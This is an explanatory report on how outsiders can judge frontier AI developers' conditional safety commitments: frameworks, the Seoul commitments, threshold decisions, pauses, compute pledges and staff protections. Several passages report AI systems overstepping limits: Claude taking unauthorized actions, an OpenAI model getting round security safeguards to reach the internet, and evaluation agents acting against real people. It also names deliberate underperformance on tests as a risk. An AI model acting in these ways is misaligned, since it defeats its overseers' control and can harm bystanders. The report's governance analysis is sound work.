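# Assessing frontier AI developers' safety commitments before a high-risk capability threshold is reached

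## Conditional safety commitments and why they are hard to judge early

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, many of them have published policies on how they will identify, test for and limit severe risks from those models. These policies are generally called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

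METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published its first that September. Twelve developers had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of these policies rest on conditional commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model reaches this level of dangerous ability, we will do that". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues that this structure suits risks that have not yet appeared, because it keeps developers from building safeguards too early or starting on them too late. But it also makes the promises hard to judge from outside, because the promised action isn't due until a model reaches the stated level, and nobody can observe before then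 whether the developer takes it.

### How a framework works

The condition in these commitments is a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means beyond what that person could get from the tools available in 2021.

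The "then" is a set of safeguards, or measures that limit harm. For a model rated High in biology and chemistry, OpenAI promises security controls that meet a set standard and protections against misuse "before external deployment". At Critical, where a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. If it has already specified them when a model reaches Critical, the clause does not require it to stop.

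Safeguards can change who can use a model as well as what the model will do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released in two forms. Fable has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Mythos has looser filters, and organisations in those fields must apply for access.

To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, developers run capability evaluations, which are tests for a dangerous ability. These tests can easily understate what a model can do, so developers also use elicitation, which means giving the model tools, better prompts or repeated attempts to draw out its full ability. Someone then uses the results to make a threshold decision, a formal judgement that the model has reached the threshold, that it has not, or that the developer cannot rule it out. At OpenAI an internal Safety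 Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

Outsiders get much of their information about this from the system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has sections on the model's training, its use inside the company, the evaluations behind each capability rating, and safeguards.

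The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two judgements. The first is whether a model has reached the threshold at which an ability could enable extreme harm. The second, made later, is whether the model is acceptable to train further or deploy once safeguards are in place. A developer can get the first right and still overestimate its own safeguards in the second.

### The Seoul commitments

The closest thing to a common standard for these promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea secured the agreement, which is voluntary. The companies listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation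 Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

The signatories promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They would take input from trusted parties such as their home governments, explain how they had chosen the thresholds, monitor how close their models were to them, and set out in advance what they would do if a model reached one. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, they promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

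The promises on accountability are less substantial. Companies agreed to follow their own commitments, keep their internal governance under review, and assign people and sufficient resources to the work. They also promised to publish how they were implementing their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They would share more sensitive details with trusted parties, including governments. Finally, they agreed to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing their models and frameworks, so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders are involved.

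*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that reproduces the full text of the agreement, welcomed it but pointed out that a company could comply without settling where the thresholds sit or whether the mitigations are sufficient, the two most important questions. The post also complained that people gave almost no attention to whether companies were following their existing policies.

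### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Suppose a developer has promised to stop deployment if its model reaches a certain threshold, and none of its models has come close. The developer has had no opportunity to break the promise, so its record so far is no guide to what it will do when stopping becomes expensive.

In an example with invented numbers, 200 developers look the same from outside, but 100 will keep their promise when the threshold is reached and 100 will not. An observer therefore starts out 50% confident that any one of them will keep its word. Before the threshold, all 200 have a clean record, so learning that a particular developer has one doesn't show which group it belongs to, and the observer stays at 50%.

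Suppose a sign appears in 60 out of 100 reliable developers and 20 out of 100 unreliable ones. Of the 80 developers that show it, 60 are reliable, so an observer who starts at even odds and finds the sign should be 75% confident that the developer is reliable. If the observer looks for the sign and doesn't find it, confidence should fall from 50% to 33%, because 40 reliable developers and 80 unreliable ones lack it. When the sign is found, only the ratio between the two rates affects how much confidence should change. Rates of 30 and 10 out of 100 would also give 75%, because even odds multiplied by three give odds of three to one.

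The following sections look for signs like this one, which developers that intend to keep their promises are more likely to show than those that don't. Two signs, each three times as likely from a developer that intends to keep its promises, would raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 90%, but only if the signs are independent. Often they won't be, because one capable policy team can produce both an impressive framework and an impressive system card. A sign can also lose its value once it is easy to copy. Publishing a framework may have been informative about a company in 2023, but it is probably much less informative now that a dozen are in circulation and laws are beginning to require them.

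Some commitments in these agreements are unconditional and can be checked now. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the AI summit in France in February 2025. Ten months after that deadline, six of the original sixteen were missing from METR's list of published frameworks: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Anthropic's early policy required evaluations at fixed intervals. In October 2024, the company reported that it had run one round three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. The report is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The three-day delay is trivial. It is more informative that the company looked for lapses and published them, since a developer that did not intend to follow its policy would have had little reason to do either.

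A developer can also avoid acting on a conditional commitment without breaking it. The developer usually decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold, so it can conclude that the model has not. It may do so in good faith, because the judgment can be difficult. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

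A developer can also change the promise. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 version was still strict. Anthropic could deploy or store a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were ready, with a provision for interim measures when they were not. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest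 protections will set the pace. Anyone who estimated in 2024 how likely Anthropic was to keep its promise to pause was therefore assessing a promise that the company later withdrew.

### Compliance and adequacy

So far the question has been compliance, or whether a developer will do what its framework requires. A separate question is adequacy, or whether the remaining risk would be acceptably low if the developer did everything in the framework. The two are also separate items in the Seoul text, under which companies are asked to explain the part outsiders play in assessing "the adequacy of their safety framework" and "their adherence to that framework".

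A developer could comply perfectly with its safety framework and still be less safe than one that missed a deadline in its own. For example, the first developer's framework might cover misuse by customers but not theft of the model, while the second's is very demanding.

Anthropic's current policy includes a table that lists the company's own plans beside what it thinks the whole industry should achieve. One row covers models that could stand in for the rare experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its existing ones, extended to more kinds of use, and work with policymakers on detection and response. It thinks the industry as a whole should have security and misuse protections good enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get through. Anthropic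 could carry out its own plan in full and still fall short of that standard. For the less severe threshold, which covers help with known weapons, it expects to meet both its own plan and the industry standard.

Compliance is easier to check, but only if the framework is specific enough for people to recognise a breach. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collects complaints that many frameworks are too vague. For instance, reasonable people could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon meant in OpenAI's first framework. He cites the British government's recommendation of thresholds on which "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree". Few current thresholds would meet that standard. Three of the twelve frameworks on METR's list, those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, had no capability thresholds.

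An outsider needs to judge both whether a developer will follow its framework and whether following it would be enough. To continue with invented numbers, someone who is 75% confident of the first and 60% confident of the second should be only 45% confident of both.

### Which thresholds developers have reached

As of 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced models that reached some of their capability thresholds. InfoQ reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (*GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity*, 2026). In November OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra, but not Sol, High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High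 AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic judged in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached its first chemical and biological threshold, which concerns help with known weapons, but not the second, which concerns novel ones. It held that view "with some uncertainty". In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had reached neither the second biological threshold nor the one for automated AI research. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees about biology but disputes the judgement on AI research. On the narrower question of whether the model could fully automate that research, METR (2026) thought it unlikely but was uncertain.

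Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI define their own thresholds on scales that don't match OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so those two companies' ratings don't show where the other developers stand. The comparison is even harder for Chinese developers, because a company can't announce that it has reached a threshold if it hasn't published one. Zhipu.ai signed at Seoul but had no framework on METR's list, and Pistillo describes a separate set of voluntary commitments in which seventeen Chinese developers promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines".

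As recently as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. For the leading developers, "before a threshold" now means before the next one up. Anthropic's next thresholds cover novel weapons and automated AI research, and OpenAI's are the Critical level in biology and chemistry and in self-improvement. For a developer that reports having reached none of its thresholds, the phrase still means before the first. OpenAI has no higher level left to reach in cybersecurity, so outsiders can compare its promise there with its conduct since September.

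## Evidence that safety practices are part of model development

If a developer's safety work can change its plans, there should be records of times when it did, such as training runs stopped early, releases delayed, or computing power given to safety teams when product teams wanted it. A developer that doesn't intend to follow its framework can still write test reports and appoint a safety officer, but it is less likely to have a history of safety decisions that went against its commercial interests. Most of these records are internal, so outsiders depend on what the company publishes, what it shows to reviewers and what leaks.

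### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety engineers divide this kind of evidence into leading and lagging indicators. Leading indicators measure the work that should prevent an accident, such as inspections finished on time, while lagging indicators count what has already gone wrong.

Oil refining shows why an industry needs to track both personal injuries and the risk of major accidents. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured about 180. A panel commissioned by BP and chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker found in 2007 that the company had taken improving personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. Those rates mostly reflect incidents such as falls and vehicle accidents, and are of very little use in judging the risk of an explosion.

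In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754, which sorts safety indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 count leaks, fires and similar events by severity. Tier 3 counts near misses, such as a process going outside its safe limits. Tier 4 covers upkeep, including whether a plant completes its inspections, training, drills and repairs on time. Companies report the first two tiers publicly and mostly use the other two internally, so even in this industry outsiders see little of the evidence that could warn of an accident beforehand.

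For an AI developer, a Tier 1 event might be a model attacking a real company's computers, and a Tier 3 event might be an attempted attack that a monitor blocked. A Tier 4 measure might be the share of capability evaluations that the developer finished before its staff began using the model. These counts can mislead, because a developer that installs better monitoring will probably record more near misses, while one with poor monitoring may record none.

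Leading indicators are also weaker evidence for AI developers than for refineries. Refiners can learn from decades of accidents which kinds of neglect lead to explosions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that AI developers may not get to learn this way, because some of the harms could be global or irreversible. Nobody yet has the data to show that a developer with a full Tier 4 record is less likely to have a catastrophe.

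### From planning to release

A developer would have the following records if its safety work could change what happened to a model.

| Record | Who can see it | How to stage it for show | What makes it hard to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated evaluations before internal use | Testers and managers; outsiders see a summary in the system card | Run a weak test, or run it after managers have decided | An outside body holds the test plan and pass mark before testing begins |
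| A named person who can stop a run | Staff and the board; outsiders see a job title | Appoint someone who never refuses anything | A log of stops, refusals and overrulings that goes to the board |
| Safeguards built early | Engineers; customers and outside testers once the safeguards are live | Publish a plan or demonstrate a prototype | The developer runs them on current models, where outsiders can attack them |
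| Rehearsals | The people who take part | Announce the drill and script it | Outsiders choose the date, and every fault gets a repair deadline |
| Internal audit | The board and senior managers | Show auditors only finished paperwork | Auditors choose what to examine and report directly to the board |
| Staff and computing budgets | Finance and research managers | Count ordinary product work as safety | Fixed definitions, with figures for chips used as well as chips promised |

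The schedule is probably the most revealing planning document. If the release date falls three days after the last dangerous-capability test, a bad result is unlikely to change much. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop, so that it would have lead time for safety and security measures. A dated forecast, with safeguards scheduled against it, would show that OpenAI had done this, and anyone who saw the forecast could later check it against events.

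For the training stage, the same document committed OpenAI to run evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. Tests during a run are valuable because the company can still change course easily. By September 2026 OpenAI wanted a stronger rule. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational.

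Someone also needs the authority to act on a bad result. Stelling and colleagues compared twelve developers' frameworks with practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and no other company described such a post in detail. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" about drastic steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores assess only the written frameworks, so a company might have a powerful risk officer its framework doesn't mention, or ignore one its framework describes in detail.

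Two developers halted or delayed some model training in 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic halted training in some environments while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which models run. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

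Both companies paused training after something had gone wrong. Fortune (2026) quoted a post by Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, saying that next time they should pause "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". The pauses show that people at both companies could stop training after an embarrassing incident. Conditional commitments usually depend on a worrying test result, which creates much less pressure to stop.

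The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a better public record of stopping work. During one of its cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations. In October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and was resuming most of its work. AISI judged for itself whether it had met its conditions, but it had already published them, so it could not quietly lower them. A developer that pauses a training run could also publish its conditions before resuming.

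Internal deployment is the hardest stage to see from outside. A model used inside the company can write its code and run its experiments, so a test just before public release comes too late to prevent harm there. OpenAI's published account of its process, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), includes a separate stage for internal deployment, in which the company tests alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and closely monitors behaviour. Assessors can ask for an evaluation dated before the first employee used the model for real work, though normally only the company can produce one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the British parliament, lists gaps in UK regulation that include controls on training and internal deployment, independent verification of safety claims, and a power to stop.

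AISI is also trying to shift attention to these earlier stages. It argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) that rapid progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially because risks now appear during development. It proposes to work with developers on the most urgently needed technical practices and controls, which could later inform formal standards. It does not want to make them mandatory.

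A developer should test its emergency procedures before release. OpenAI's 2023 framework assigned "safety drills" to its Preparedness team. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, makes broader recommendations. It sets out ten voluntary practices, including preparing staff to respond to incidents and checking containment before restarting an agent. A convincing record of a drill would include what failed, because drills that always go perfectly are probably too easy.

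An internal audit team can check whether a developer followed its safety practices during model development, because the team has access that outsiders lack. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends a chief audit executive who can also bring in outside specialists. It argues that audits of individual models give the most direct view of dangerous abilities, while audits of the company's systems and governance cover more and stay useful for longer. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, and seven got 0% for internal audit.

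### Anthropic's review of its own compliance

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy that listed four lapses. The review is one of the few detailed public records of how a developer followed its own safety policy.

The late evaluations overran a three-month interval by three days, which Anthropic said its teams used to improve their elicitation. Anthropic also replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy, though on one reading it should have amended the policy too. Some evaluations lacked elicitation methods such as best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and testers keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating the model's capabilities was low.

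The fourth lapse concerned the safety buffer, the margin between the result that triggers action and the threshold itself. The policy called for a 6x scaling buffer, so that a model that passed would probably stay below the threshold after a sixfold increase in scale. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish this. It said that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques, and that it had relied on observations and rough estimates.

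Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The missing buffer seems the most serious, because the company had promised a margin that it did not know how to measure, and anyone who relied on it in 2023 had little basis for doing so.

Anthropic addressed three of the four cases by changing the policy. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, clarified the rule about autonomy tasks, and added a note about the difficulty with the buffer. In the fourth case, the elicitation gaps, it mainly changed its practice by tracking the gaps systematically.

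A three-day overrun is an odd reason to double a three-month interval, when a two-week grace period would have been enough. There is a reasonable case for the longer interval, though, because rushed elicitation produces tests that underestimate a model, and a good test may be worth waiting for. The new policy also kept a separate trigger for models with four times the effective compute.

Publishing the lapses counts in Anthropic's favour, but a developer that only wanted to look candid could also publish a few harmless ones. Admitting a breach that embarrassed the company or drove customers away would have been more persuasive. The review is weaker evidence that the rules constrained anyone. Anthropic said it had learned that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better, but greater flexibility makes breaches rarer whether or not behaviour improves.

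### Safeguards planned before they were due

With the same update, Anthropic described the safeguards it was preparing for ASL-3, the next level of protection in its policy, which no model of its then required. To prevent misuse it planned four layers:

- access controls, with vetting for partners that needed looser restrictions;
- classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time;
- slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards;
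- procedures for finding and patching jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its restrictions.

The security plans were just as specific. Several people would have to authorise access to model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and the company would plant fake weights to catch intruders.

Anthropic called these descriptions "non-binding" and said that many of the security measures were already in place. A dated list still lets outsiders notice later if something is missing. For example, the plans included a programme to deal with insider threats, but in May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The change does not prove that Anthropic dropped the programme, but it gives anyone who reads both documents a reason to ask whether it did.

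Few developers gave outsiders as much to compare. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. Anthropic's more recent plans are also less specific in places. For example, its 2026 plan for models that could help create novel weapons largely leaves open what protections the company would add.

Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. In April it reported that it had met two of them by launching its planned "moonshot" research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both are leading indicators, but a company can launch a project or finish a report without making anything safer. Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which should be more informative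 if it publishes the results.

### Promises of staff and computing power

Safety research competes with product work for the same chips and often for the same people, so a developer's budget can show priorities that its safety framework doesn't. The best-known test is OpenAI's July 2023 promise to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company announced a team for this work called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

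Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Later that month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that its computing budget had never come close to 20% and OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

The team's experience is strong evidence that OpenAI did not keep the pledge as most people would naturally read it, which was that alignment researchers would not have to compete for compute. OpenAI could still have met the pledge read literally, since it had three years left and could have spent the remaining compute on alignment elsewhere in the company.

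The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because "to date" limited it to a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, OpenAI had pledged 20, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If its supply later grew to 500 units a year, OpenAI could keep the pledge while giving alignment research only 1% of that supply.

Staff numbers are also hard for outsiders to interpret. AiSeek's news summary *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026) cites TechCrunch as reporting that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. That could be a large sacrifice, but outsiders would need to know how many people stayed on capabilities work and how long the others will be away. For computing power, the most useful figures would be how much the safety teams requested, received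 and used. OpenAI's leaders had such figures in 2023 and 2024, and the public learned about the shortfall in computing power for safety work from people who had left or were willing to talk to a reporter.

### Delays that no threshold required

A developer can provide evidence before any threshold is reached by giving something up when its framework doesn't require it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. ABC News reported that, according to Amodei, no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision, and the company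 would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress by January (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. It paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company's framework did not require any of this. In April, the company had added a clarification that it could still pause development even when the policy did not require it.

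Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and so does most of the progress toward those capabilities. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If it applied throughout the period of rapid AI progress he forecasts, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

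The two claims are compatible, because Amodei is describing how much the delay hurts Anthropic and Lifland is describing how much it delays dangerous AI. A company could lose six weeks of its lead and substantial revenue while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. The harm to Anthropic matters more for judging whether it will keep promises that hurt its business. Lifland's estimate also leaves out the purpose Anthropic gave for the delay. If the six weeks produce much better protection for the weights, that could be worth more than delaying dangerous AI by two or three days.

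A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked how anyone could tell whether the delay set Anthropic back. The company might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. That is some protection, but it depends on staff who know the original schedule and are willing to risk their jobs. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Announcing a delay is weaker evidence that a company would accept a real loss when its shares rise the same day.

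Internal records of the training schedule before the decision, and of how the reserved chips were used in November and December, would settle much of this. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to embed in the company might be able to check both.

Amodei also claims that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice because of circumstances outsiders can't easily see. The November delay should still raise an observer's confidence in Anthropic somewhat, because a company with no interest in slowing down would have been less likely to announce a delay, set a condition for extending it and invite people to check. But six weeks is a small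 test compared with a pause of unknown length while competitors continue.

### Staff who object

Employees can see the developer's schedules, its budgets and which tests it did not run. Outsiders therefore have more reason to trust the other evidence if employees can object without losing their jobs.

In its October 2024 safety framework, Anthropic promised staff a way to report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework. It promised to protect them from retaliation and to give them a route to the board if the complaint concerned that officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026, the company published an updated Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy, which it had released internally in February. The update added reporting channels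 and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option could matter a great deal, since an engineer who is unsure whether a late test counts as a breach may not want to start an investigation.

A policy is easy to write, and outsiders can't tell whether a reporting channel is unused because staff have nothing to report or because they are afraid to use it. It would help if the company published each year how many reports it received, how many it upheld, what it changed as a result, and whether the people who made them still work there.

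OpenAI's record is more troubled. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI said it would not enforce those terms. On 9 October 2026 it announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers rejected this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was part of his job.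 In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. Safety researchers handle some of a developer's most sensitive material, and a responsible developer would need to enforce confidentiality rules on them too, but one that wanted to silence its critics could give the same explanation. It would help to know what the rules allowed staff to tell METR, whether OpenAI had disciplined people on other teams for similar breaches, and whether someone independent of management had reviewed the decision. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its remaining safety staff now have a reason to hesitate before telling evaluators something unwelcome. OpenAI could reduce this hesitation by publishing clear rules on what employees may share with outside evaluators,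 and by letting the evaluators confirm that staff are using them.

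## How developers decide a threshold has not been reached, and what non-disclosure hides

When a developer decides that a model is below a threshold, it can keep training, using or releasing that model without the stronger safeguards. The developer makes many choices in reaching that decision, but outsiders often see only the conclusion.

### From threat scenario to sign-off

Developers start with threat scenarios, which describe how a model could contribute to severe harm. A scenario for biological weapons might specify who the attacker is, what they already know and which steps the model would make easier. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers usually base these scenarios on historical data and experts' analysis of what models will be able to do. Historical data is limited. Google described its estimates of harm from chemical, biological,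 radiological and nuclear misuse of Gemini 3 Pro as "highly uncertain", though still useful for deciding which scenarios to prioritise.

A developer that leaves a scenario out at this stage probably won't test for it later. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that it put biological risks first, ran no chemical evaluations of its own and relied on partners for chemical, radiological and nuclear assessments.

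The developer then chooses its tests. The easiest option is to compare the new model with an older one it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, the developer may not need to test further. This rarely helps with a company's most capable model, which usually scores higher than every earlier one. The developer can instead test for a bottleneck, an ability that experts think attackers need and lack, such as laboratory skill. The most direct method is to simulate much of an attack safely. Novices attempt the steps with or without the model, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. Simulations take much longer than question sets, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to rely on the questions.

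The developer also has to decide what a score means. Anthropic uses "rule-out" tests, which a model must fail for the company to conclude that it lacks an ability, and harder "rule-in" tests, which suggest that a model has the ability if it passes. On one set of virology tasks, a score below 50% ruled out the lower biological threshold, a score above 80% counted towards ruling it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on the influenza task. Two older Claude models had scored 84.5% and 89%, although Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model so far. A difference of a few points on such a test is therefore weak evidence. The 79% score didn't affect the safeguards, because Opus 4.6 already had those that the lower threshold required.

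Elicitation leaves even more room for discretion. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort that likely attackers would make, given their resources and alternatives, so testers have to guess how skilled and patient those attackers are. Testers often use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since real attackers may find ways around refusals. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 from different points in training, including some without safety training, and used the highest score among them.

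One of Anthropic's results shows how much elicitation can matter. The task was to speed up a kernel, a piece of low-level code that does much of the computation in an AI system. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, Opus 4.6 made the code up to 190 times faster. With an experimental scaffold, the speedup reached 427 times. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours, so the model fell just short of the 8-hour level with the standard scaffold and went well past the 40-hour level with the experimental one.

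The developer then compares the result with the threshold and allows for a safety buffer. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this buffer because people often find better prompts and tools soon after a model's release. A developer can also give its test results an expiry date. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a copy kept by the tracking site ConductAtlas, uses the phrase "acceptable safety buffer" in connection with critical capability levels, Google's capability thresholds. Choosing an acceptable buffer is partly a business decision, because a wide buffer makes the company pay for stronger safeguards earlier.

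Developers rely on expert judgement when tests can no longer show whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's automated tests had become so easy that they could not rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the next biological threshold, which at the time covered substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The company therefore relied mainly on trials with people and on expert attempts to misuse the model. In one trial, participants with access to the model performed about twice as well as those without it, but experts judged none of the resulting plans highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, though someone who gave more weight to the doubled performance could have decided otherwise. Anthropic acknowledged substantial uncertainty, partly because restrictions on access to information limited what it knew about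 possible attackers.

For Opus 4.6, specialist teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, a separate internal team called Alignment Stress Testing criticised it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then made the final decision. No test score was binding on them, and even a rule-in result was only one part of the evidence. This is reasonable because tests can be wrong in either direction, but it gives the final say to a chief executive who is also responsible for the company's revenue.

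### What an inability argument must prove

A developer that releases a model without stronger safeguards often relies on an inability argument, a reasoned case that the model is safe because it lacks the dangerous ability. The argument needs all of these claims to be true:

- attackers could not cause the harm with the model's help unless it had this ability;
- the tests measure the ability;
- the testers got as much out of the model as a determined attacker could;
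- the model did not deliberately underperform;
- the conclusion will still hold just before the next round of tests.

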